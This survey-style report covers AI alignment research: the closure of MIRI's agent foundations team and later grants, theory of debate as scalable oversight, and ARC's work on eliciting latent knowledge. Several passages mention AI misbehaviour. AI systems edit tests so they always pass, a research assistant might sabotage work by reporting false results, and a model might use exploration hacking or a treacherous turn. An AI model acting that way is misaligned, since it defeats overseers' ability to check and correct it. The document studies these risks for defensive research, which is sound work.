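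MIRI's stated reason was that Nate Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, became "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" as AI capabilities advanced. The leadership considered but decided against giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds and MIRI as fiscal sponsor, an arrangement MIRI already had with the forecasting group AI Impacts.

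MIRI could have afforded to continue, and the announcement of the closure did not mention cost. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Earlier in the year, it had expected its reserves to fall below its usual minimum of two years' spending by the end of 2024, but low costs and rising share prices prevented that.

Some observers found the decision odd because MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development, and the point of a halt would be to give slow research time to succeed. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would pay off only after a pause. The employee personally thought it good on balance that agent foundations research existed, but said MIRI's leaders were not hopeful enough about it to keep supporting it themselves.

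### The search for a new home

Just over a month after losing his job, Demski still had no funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the process that led to the closure, and then on grant applications and job searches. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly the same research. He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pledge monthly payments, but did not expect it to become his main income. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then available to earn a salary.

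Someone advising the former team on setting up an organization had at first drafted an open letter against the closure, but decided after talking to the researchers that they would be better off with their own organization, where they could raise money and set their own agendas. Fiscal sponsorship looked likely to work for most of them, but the team "has not cohered around a leadership structure or agenda yet". Another commenter thought that pushing for a common agenda would be a mistake, and that an umbrella organization for individual researchers was the right place to start. The adviser mostly agreed, so the lack of a single plan was partly a choice.

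The umbrella became AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. It applied on behalf of several former MIRI researchers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for wealthy donors to fund. The adviser later reported that AFFINE had received only relatively small sums and that researchers still looked likely to apply separately. The adviser hoped a more structured organization would appear, or that someone would join AFFINE and make it a better home for the researchers.

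The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists two grants for AFFINE, $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design, both funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the same round, four individual research programmes in agent foundations received a total of $1.28 million. The largest grant, $593,000, went to the programme of Sam Eisenstat, a former MIRI researcher.

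Two of the six evaluators on the round's main panel were Soares, MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive. There is little evidence in the figures that they blocked money for the team they had let go. The main panel contributed only $43,000 of AFFINE's $244,000, but it recommended $251,000 for Eisenstat and $293,000 for Payor, Wentworth and Lorell combined, so it evidently preferred to fund agent foundations researchers directly. The announcement does not break the recommendations down by evaluator, so it does not show what Soares or Bourgon thought of AFFINE.

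Kosoy's programme moved to a new organization in the same period. The Israeli non-profit ALTER (2024), which had hosted work on infra-Bayesianism, reported that it was separating this work from its other activities. By 2025 Kosoy had the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which received $140,000 through a fiscal sponsor. If CORAL employs the three full-time equivalents that Arb Research estimates for the learning-theoretic agenda, adding it to McAleese's count would raise the direction's total staff in new organizations from one full-time equivalent to four.

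Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal in 2023 to work on giving an AI a formally specified goal. According to the records of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), totalled by the fund's rules, Orthogonal was due $713,000. Of this, $275,000 came from an emergency grant and $438,000 from the first instalment of a grant from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme that Tallinn also funded. The figure of $55,000 that has circulated for Orthogonal's July 2023 grant matches only the second Lightspeed instalment, which the earlier emergency grant replaced. In 2025, McAleese estimated Orthogonal's staff at one full-time equivalent.

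### The direction in 2026

The grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2026 has a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

| Recipient | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AFFINE | $244,000 | $203,000 |
| Dovetail | – | $1,019,000 |
| Iliad | – | $179,000 |
| Eisenstat | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| Payor | $202,000 | $207,000 |
| Wentworth | $258,000 | – |
| Lorell | $230,000 | – |
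| CORAL | $140,000 | – |
| Total | $1,667,000 | $2,108,000 |

A dash means the list has no entry under that name, perhaps because an application was rejected or because nobody applied. Orthogonal does not appear in either year. Iliad runs conferences and training in mathematical alignment research, and all but $20,000 of the money for it is a pledge to match other people's donations.

Dovetail, a group of about five people led by Alex Altair, accounts for nearly half the 2026 total. Its grant of about $1 million is a big change for a group that size. If each pair of amounts follows the order in which the fund names the two donors, $1 million of Dovetail's money came from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn. Moskovitz supplied about 85% of the 2026 total. Tallinn's contribution fell from $1.67 million to $309,000, perhaps because he saw that another donor was covering the same applicants.

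AFFINE has meanwhile become more like a school. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar for thirty participants, whose mentors included Demski and Kosoy. The organizers told participants not to aim for results they could finish in a month, but many did not believe them at first. AFFINE argues that newcomers drift towards problems that others have already made precise, because work that outsiders can easily assess brings status and funding. It plans another seminar, a longer fellowship and possibly a research retreat. The fellowship might eventually give some researchers a place to work, but these plans do not yet amount to the permanent institute that the former MIRI team lacked.

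AI tools may also weaken the argument that this research is too slow. Demski told AFFINE that with a recent version of Claude he could "just keep going and keep making progress" in a way that was new to him. AFFINE expects such systems to help mostly with well-posed mathematics, leaving people to find the right questions. If so, researchers may soon prove theorems about tiling much faster but still take as long to work out which theorems would make an AI safe.

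MIRI has more money than it did when it closed the team. At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described two main teams, communications and governance, plus "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to have $10 million left before its fundraiser. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor $2.9 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. The fund's records list MIRI as the charity receiving Eisenstat's 2026 grant and half of his 2025 grant. MIRI therefore now handles outside money for one former colleague's research, an arrangement it declined to make for the whole team in 2024.

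### Which explanation fits

MIRI's decision is good evidence that the work was hard. The organization had two years of reserves when it stopped funding research it had supported for a decade, and it gave slow progress as the reason. But it was judging whether agent foundations could produce useful results before very powerful AI arrived. A funder who expected AI to advance more slowly could have agreed with MIRI about the research and kept funding it. Researchers still proved new theorems about natural latents, imprecise hypotheses and embedded agents, but they had much less success connecting those theorems to the systems that companies were building.

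A shortage of founders best explains why the researchers who carried on did not form a new institute, which the difficulty of the work does not explain. The grants in the 2025 column add up to about 30% of MIRI's total spending in 2024. That would have paid for a small institute if the recipients had wanted one and someone had been willing to run it. Most recipients applied alone, and AFFINE's adviser was still looking for someone to build the organization. Money alone was not enough, since Orthogonal had both a founder and $713,000 and remained tiny.

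Funding was still a problem for some people. Demski spent months looking for it, and CORAL's $140,000 would be a small budget for three researchers. Dovetail may have received its million dollars because it was an established group with a leader, or it may have had to wait for a donor who had not previously taken part in the fund's rounds. It is hard to tell which from a single grant. A donor deciding whether to back a leaderless network, and a researcher deciding whether to lead it, would also have known that MIRI had just given up on the work.

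## Theory of scalable oversight

A company that trains a model on people's ratings relies on those people to tell good work from bad. When the work becomes too long or difficult for them to judge, training begins to reward whatever looks good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a mild version of this already happens in badly configured coding exercises, where AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass.

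Scalable oversight methods use AI to help human judges, and theorists have worked mostly on one such method, debate. They specify rules for a contest between AI systems and try to prove that honesty wins under certain assumptions about the contestants, the judge and the question. Experimenters run such contests with people or current models and count how often the judge reaches the right answer. Their experiments show how debate works with today's debaters, who may argue much less well than later ones, whereas a proof can cover systems that nobody has built yet, but only if they satisfy its assumptions.

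### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a training method called debate in 2018. One AI system answers a question and another attacks the answer. They take turns narrowing the dispute until it is small enough for a person to judge. The winner gets a reward, which reinforces the behaviour that won.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a company's software. Its opponent claims that one function gives the wrong result on a certain input, and the first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The opponent then attacks a single step, which calls outside software, by saying that the company runs a different version from the one in the manual. The judge only has to look up the version number.

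The theoretical case for debate is that it can narrow a very large dispute to a single step that a judge can check. For example, Alice and Bob might disagree about the result of a calculation with 2²⁰⁰ steps, which would take any computer longer than the age of the universe, although its memory at any moment would fit on a page. Alice must state both the result and what the memory contained halfway through. If her result is wrong, at least one half of the calculation contains an error, and Bob picks that half. Alice then states what the memory contained at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 200 rounds, one step is left, and the judge checks it, having read about 200 pages in total.

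Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a general version of this. A judge is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An efficient judge that watches two optimal debaters can settle every question in the class PSPACE, which contains all the problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. An efficient judge that checks one written solution, with no opponent to challenge it, can settle only questions in the class NP. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano let the debaters cross-examine each other, which extended the result to the class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

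The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. An honest Alice can state the halfway point only if she has carried out 2¹⁹⁹ steps, and Bob needs similar computing power to know which half is wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a person could supervise models capable of solving such problems, a conclusion that *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls "tempting".

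*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible when a calculation has to consult a black box, meaning something that gives answers without revealing how it reached them. Human judgement is a black box in this sense. A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient judge of anything in PSPACE, but the theorem requires a precise mathematical definition of the problem, and its result does not hold when the calculation has to consult a black box.

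### Obfuscated arguments

Before models could argue well enough, Barnes ran debates between people at OpenAI. Her debaters disputed the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the physics. She found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop them, until she found one she could not stop. Irving, who had hired her, described it to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, but neither side knew where. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake, and the dishonest debater would reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

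Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again, giving 1,000 small steps, of which one is wrong. The honest debater has to choose a part to attack at each of the three levels. Since he can only guess, he finds the wrong step and wins in only one debate out of 1,000. A judge who checks 100 steps at random instead of one will find the flaw 10% of the time, and needs to check 950 to find it 95% of the time. Debate was supposed to save the judge from reading that much of the argument.

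The judge cannot distrust arguments just because they are long, since an honest argument with 1,000 correct steps would look the same as a flawed one. It is also little reassurance that every step looks sound. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only 37%.

Factoring gives a clearer example. A quick test can show that the product of two secret 300-digit primes is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. If Alice says the number is prime, she can divide the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test and know that one of the ten claims is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to solve the kind of factoring problem that protects bank transfers.

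Irving thinks the problem would affect any method that uses AI systems to help supervise AI systems, including methods companies already use, if developers relied on it for models well beyond human ability. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a good solution. He co-authored the two main attempts at a solution.

### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, proposed in 2023, Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can check every step himself because he has learned to predict how people would judge each one. If a step is wrong, he points to it, and the judge examines only that step.

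For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, while the human judge answers the same small number of questions however long the calculation is. Ignoring constant factors, the honest debater needs about 130,000 operations for 10,000 steps and 20 million for a million steps. It wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extended the result to judges who sometimes answer the same question differently, and they formalized that theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

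The drawback is that a complete argument must exist. A coding model would have to document every part of its program in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This loses much of debate's appeal, since the debaters no longer save effort by examining only the disputed part. A model may also have no complete argument for some of its most useful answers. Irving observes that people often guess an answer by instinct and make up the reasoning afterwards, and he expects models to do the same.

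### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, still narrows the debate to smaller parts of a claim, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses a part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. She receives a reward proportional to his error, but only if she has the direction right. At the last level, a person supplies the true answer.

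In the example of the liar's 1,000 steps, suppose Bob believes that exactly one of the first ten parts is false but has no idea which. He can consistently give the whole claim a probability of zero and each part a probability of 90%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably choose a true part, and Bob's figure for it is wrong by only 10 percentage points. When she splits that part into ten, he gives each new part 99%, and at the last level 99.9%. When a person then confirms that the step is correct, Bob is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing. Alice therefore loses unless she can find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the older debate Bob lost because he could not find the flaw in her argument.

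Real arguments are messier than this, and Bob may not know how many flaws they contain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can still find suitable probabilities if he plays repeatedly against a copy of Alice and adjusts them until she can't tell them from the truth.

Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. If her argument has ten parts and needs all of them, he can say that one must be false, give each a probability of 90%, and leave her with the same small errors to point out. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that do not depend too delicately on their parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most

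ρ × ε

A small ρ means a robust argument. Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies. If the critic chooses that quarter at random, each favourable study is discredited with probability 1/4 but the majority is certain to be overturned, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. If an argument needs all of its ten parts, a single failure chosen at random overturns it while each part fails with probability only 1/10, so ρ = 10.

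Stability affects only how useful the protocol is. An honest Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable, but a true argument with no stable version also loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by saying that people's judgements are imprecise, so an argument that needs many of them all to be right should be treated with suspicion.

The theorem also requires an honest Alice to know the answer to every smaller question her argument could lead to. Bob may need more computing power than Alice, and the upper limit on the difference includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each level. That factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten. The protocol saves a lot over full written arguments only when ρ is much smaller than q. This requires many parts, so the proof is weakest where the protocol would help most. A trained model might need far less computing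 power than the limit allows, but nobody has proved this.

The main theorem in the first published version was wrong because its definition of stability used the chance that a part is false given the answers to other parts, instead of each part's overall chance of being false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired the proof, and were added as co-authors on the corrected paper of July 2026.

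### What theorists found in 2026

Chen, Li and Xun then wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. Their protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but is simpler. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into parts and says which are true. The other, Bob, either picks a part to continue with or shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses at once.

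For example, Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support an assumption she made. If most of the 99 do not, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of her 66, so a paper that Bob picks at random from the 66 has about a one in four chance of exposing her. If she had claimed 50 of 99, one misdescribed paper would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob could object that the argument was too sensitive to a single error.

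With five levels of argument, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is about (1/4)⁵, or one in 1,024. He would have a 99% chance of catching it at least once in about 4,700 debates, whereas the full tree of claims has 99⁵ branches, about 9.5 billion.

The new guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, in which Bob's best strategy depends on the particular Alice he faces and honesty is rewarded only on average over many questions. Under the new rules, honest play is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

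The same paper has a negative result that may matter more. If the sturdiest way of arguing a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flaw. Suppose a claim has no sturdier argument than the liar's, which has ten necessary parts at each of three levels. Finding a flaw then takes on the order of 10³, or 1,000, queries, as many as the argument has steps, so such a protocol cannot do much better than checking every step.

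Many important arguments, including mathematical proofs, fail if one step fails. The 2023 paper's main example is legal contracts, partly because a misplaced comma can cost a company millions. Sometimes a claim can also be supported by an argument that doesn't depend on every step, as when a programmer checks a piece of code with many overlapping tests instead of a line-by-line proof. Nobody knows how often that is possible for the work people will want to supervise. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption, which all previous theory of debate had made.

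Other theorists questioned whether a second debater is always necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops proofs by a single prover for calculations that consult a black box. Li and colleagues describe one that works if errors in a small share of the judgements would not change the result, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether a debater could defend a claim without revealing the evidence for it, as a company with trade secrets might wish to. It extends an impossibility result that rules this out, even under a weak definition of privacy, for debates in which the honest opponent has limited computing power.

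All these proofs show that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training would find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that theorists should therefore put learning at the centre of the subject.

### Experiments with people and models

Experimental results are encouraging but limited. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge hears from a single adviser told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three studies in which judges, some human and some AI, were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' mistakes occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

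In many of the successful experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as the text of a story. The benefit has not carried over to cases where everyone has the same information and the debaters' only advantage is better reasoning, which is the advantage a more capable AI would often have. Current models are also poor debaters. Irving says their accuracy falls after a couple of turns, while people can keep up an argument for hours. The hidden flaws that defeated Barnes's human debaters may therefore be rare in experiments with models only because the models can't yet build arguments elaborate enough to contain them.

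### Asymptotic guarantees and the AISI safety case

Theorists hope that proofs about debate will support an asymptotic guarantee, which holds only with enough data, training time and model capacity. Such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so theorists have to assume that training works well and prove what would follow.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, tried to set out what else would have to be true. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The four authors, all at AISI, considered an AI system slightly more capable than people that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments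 in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for twelve hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper before the company resets the data centre.

The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
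3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction small.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The asymptotic guarantee is the claim that a system that plays the debate game well will be honest. Theorems about debate are supposed to establish this claim, while the other claims rest mostly on different evidence.

Claim 4 limits the argument to low-stakes work, where no single decision can do much damage. Suppose the worst decision costs a company £1,000 and the company retrains the system after every 50 decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system would grow in proportion to 1,000 × 50 × √T, where T is the number of decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the average loss would be £500 per decision after 10,000 decisions and £50 after a million. A low average would not protect the company if a single decision could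 ruin it.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for safety from their sketch. The sketch needs a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, and were writing a month before the version with the faulty theorem appeared. The sketch also needs people whose judgements reliably reward correct answers, so it excludes questions that involve value judgements.

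It also needs some assurance that the system performs as well as it can during training. A system could preserve a bad habit by never using the arguments that would expose it, so that training never rewarded them. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule it out. One of their suggestions is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is evidence that she was not holding back.

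*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper, argues that AI researchers tend to write a safety case after development to justify a system that already exists, whereas engineers in industries with a long record of managing danger use one to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most safety cases for AI, since it specifies how to train the system and continues training it in use, but it is still an argument for a hypothetical system. Irving's summary in 2026, a year after he co-wrote the sketch, was that "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale."

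### Who housed the work

In the late 2010s, Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, was the closest this direction had to an organization of its own. Ought tested whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into small pieces for others who never saw the whole question. It then built Elicit, an AI tool that helps researchers search and summarize papers. Unlike the research on splitting up questions, Elicit had users who would pay for it, and in September 2023 it became a separate company led by Ought's former leaders. Ought's ideas had some influence on the theory. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doubly-efficient debate is closely connected to a 2022 proposal by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought to supervise an AI system's reasoning as well as its results.

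OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and disbanded it in May 2024 when both men left. The team's best-known work on oversight was an experiment in training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, so the field lost a large experimental group but little theory when the team closed. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Arb Research lists him as leader of a Scalable Alignment team there.

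Sam Bowman's NYU Alignment Research Group also ran experiments, including some of the debates between people that later papers cite as evidence. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates the group's closure to 2024 but gives no reason. Bowman now leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment evaluations.

The proofs came mainly from Google DeepMind and AISI. The 2023 paper was the work of three researchers at DeepMind, which has a team for what it calls amplified oversight. One of them, Irving, then became chief scientist at AISI, where the alignment team produced the safety case and ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million grant programme. Chen is at Berkeley, and Li and Xun are at the University of Texas at Austin.

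In 2026, Irving and two colleagues from AISI's alignment team founded the non-profit Resolution, originally called Sequent, with the leaders of Timaeus. At the time, several small non-profits worked on alignment theory, but no large one did. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and covers several subjects, including scalable oversight. Coefficient Giving has awarded it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

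### Too few theorists

Anthropic, DeepMind and AISI all had people working on oversight, and some of the researchers from the groups that closed went to one of them. But few people or organizations worked on the theory. Six people wrote the three main papers on debate protocols between 2023 and 2026, and Brown-Cohen is an author of all three. The faulty theorem was the central result of the most promising protocol, and people outside the original team corrected it. Errors in new proofs are common, but a subject with more theorists would probably catch them sooner.

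Irving says that AI companies do "hardly" any theory. That is a little unfair to DeepMind, but his explanation is plausible. Companies have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work, and they keep seeing new successes, so they have little reason to hire people to prove theorems about systems they haven't built. Host organizations kept a few theorists employed but didn't expand the field much.

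The flow of papers in 2026 suggests that difficulty was not keeping researchers away. Theorists had precise problems to work on, and newcomers from universities solved some of them quickly. Irving came to found an organization partly by accident, since he left AISI because his partner wanted to return to the United States. Resolution says that funders are now unable to spend their money partly because too few experienced researchers are available to join founding teams, and admits that it may worsen this shortage by hiring the same people.

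## Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) want a model to report what it knows without relying, as debate does, on an opponent to keep it honest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had recently founded.

Their example is an AI-controlled vault that holds a diamond. A network called the predictor learns to forecast what the vault's cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. A planning program then looks for actions that lead to footage people like. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and put a photograph in front of the camera, which makes the footage look just as good. To forecast that footage, the predictor has to represent the photograph somehow, but people who see only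 the footage don't know about it.

### Two reporters with the same score

An obvious remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in plain language. Researchers would ask it whether the diamond is still in the vault in cases where they know what happened, and reward correct answers. But two very different reporters would do well. A direct translator would report what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a human simulator would report what a person watching the footage would believe.

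| Where the diamond is | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | A diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Stolen | An empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Stolen | A photograph of the diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The reporters differ only when the footage fools people, and then people can't supply the right label. Researchers could stage some thefts with fake footage and label them correctly. That would rule out a reporter that simulates a naive viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who knows only about the staged tricks.

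Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because training then favours the simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and the cameras fool them in 100, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches only 9,900.

### Builder and breaker

ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so its researchers tested ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a plausible predictor for which the method would produce a human simulator. The builder then revises the method or gives up on it. This takes no experiments, so researchers can reject a bad idea in an afternoon. But they may also reject a method because of a counterexample involving a network that nobody will ever train.

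The builder might give the labellers AI assistants, so that fewer tricks fool them. The breaker answers that the reporter can simulate a person with an assistant, who will still miss some tricks. The builder might then penalize complicated reporters, hoping that translation is simpler than simulating a person. That fails if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours. A predictor that tracks atoms may have nothing that corresponds to "the diamond", and translating from atoms could be more complicated than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues call this difficulty ontology identification and treat it as the crucial part of ELK.

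In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC awarded eight people a total of $70,000 for the first 30 proposals. In total, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

No contest entry solved the problem. One family of proposals involved training the reporter to be useful to another AI system that lacked the predictor's knowledge, since true answers should help that system more than false ones. This fails if the reporter gives people the simulator's answer but encodes the useful facts in its choice of words, where the other system can read them. A few hundred thousand dollars in prizes attracted many people to a hard theoretical problem for a few weeks, but most of them did not continue working on it.

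### Explanations and anomalies

ARC's next plan was to examine why the cameras show a diamond. Normally they show one because it is in the vault, but after the theft they show one because of the photograph. If researchers could state the normal reason in a form that a computer can check, they could raise an alarm whenever it did not apply. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents this as a way to tell real safety from tampering. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu discussed using the same technique to catch a treacherous turn, in which a model that has behaved well suddenly does serious harm.

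ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three parts: define "explanation" mathematically, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened for the reason given. ARC expected finding explanations to be the main technical risk.

A mathematical proof would be an excellent explanation, but nobody can prove much about a large neural network. ARC therefore turned to heuristic arguments, which mathematicians often use to decide what is probably true. For example, about one in 21 numbers near a billion is prime. If a number's being prime had no bearing on whether the number two higher is prime, about one in 430 would start a pair of twin primes, such as 11 and 13. But if a number is odd, so is the number two higher. Allowing for this and for similar facts about divisibility by 3, 5 and so on changes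 the estimate to about one in 325, which is very close to the real figure. In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu tried to formalize this method of presuming that quantities are independent and revising the estimate when someone points out a connection.

Anomaly detection can raise false alarms. If the vault catches fire for the first time and the AI saves the diamond by flooding the room, the usual explanation no longer applies, even though nobody has tampered with anything. ARC never had a precise rule for distinguishing harmless novelty from deception.

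### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's programme relies on the belief that any very surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. In 2025, Neyman and others at ARC proposed a precise version of this belief for reversible circuits, which map each string of bits to a different output.

Take a circuit that scrambles strings of 3n bits, and consider the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. A random scrambling would give each a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so the expected number of matches is

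2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ

For n = 10, that is 1,024 matches. The chance of having none is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with no matches surely has some special structure.

The conjecture is that an efficient program exists for checking explanations of such structure. The program must accept at least one reasonably short explanation for every circuit with no matches, but reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits. This is easier than proving that a circuit has no matches, because the program may accept explanations for a few circuits that do have matches. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that explanations exist, and finding them could still take too long to be practical.

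### Matching random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted the more measurable goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). The usual way to estimate how often a model fails is to run it many times and count the failures. ARC wants to estimate this from the model's weights instead. Its matching sampling principle is roughly the conjecture that, given suitable advice about the model's structure, such a method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation (*AlgZoo*).

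ARC calls its estimates "mechanistic", a term it has not fully defined. The main rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Mike Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), illustrates this with the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. If someone checked 1,000 of these numbers and found that 520 qualified, a pollster would estimate 52%. A mechanistic estimator would count the 1,000 known cases and presume 50% for the rest, which gives about 50.000002%. By the same rule, a model's good behaviour in 1,000 tests is no reason in itself to expect good behaviour in the next one.

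ARC's best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then, in ARC's main case, replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that starts from a known distribution of inputs and works out statistics of the activity in each layer, up to the output. For a single neuron whose weighted input follows the standard bell curve, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Averaging 100 sample runs would typically miss this by about 0.06.

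For a network of width n and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, sampling takes a trillion operations and ARC's algorithm takes a billion, ignoring constant factors. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, where the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. The algorithm still often ran slower than sampling because ARC had not optimized it for real hardware.

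The result for rare events is more relevant to safety. With enough computing power for 10,000 runs, sampling would probably miss an event that happens once in a million runs. ARC's algorithm can sometimes estimate the probability of such an event to within 30%.

This applies only to networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. Training creates structure that the algorithm does not track, so the algorithm would need advice about what has changed. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, from one stage of training to the next, to be much harder.

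### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's reply

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. His greatest worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), which he wrote with ARC's support, is about what he calls empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the model explains why that man became president. An explanation of the model therefore has to accept some facts without explaining them. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" without explanation, it is useless for detecting deception.

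ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line by giving the search for explanations a limited budget and a score that would steer it towards the important facts. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. For example, a model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. If the score rewards finding deeper explanations, the search could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never explain why the model behaves well.

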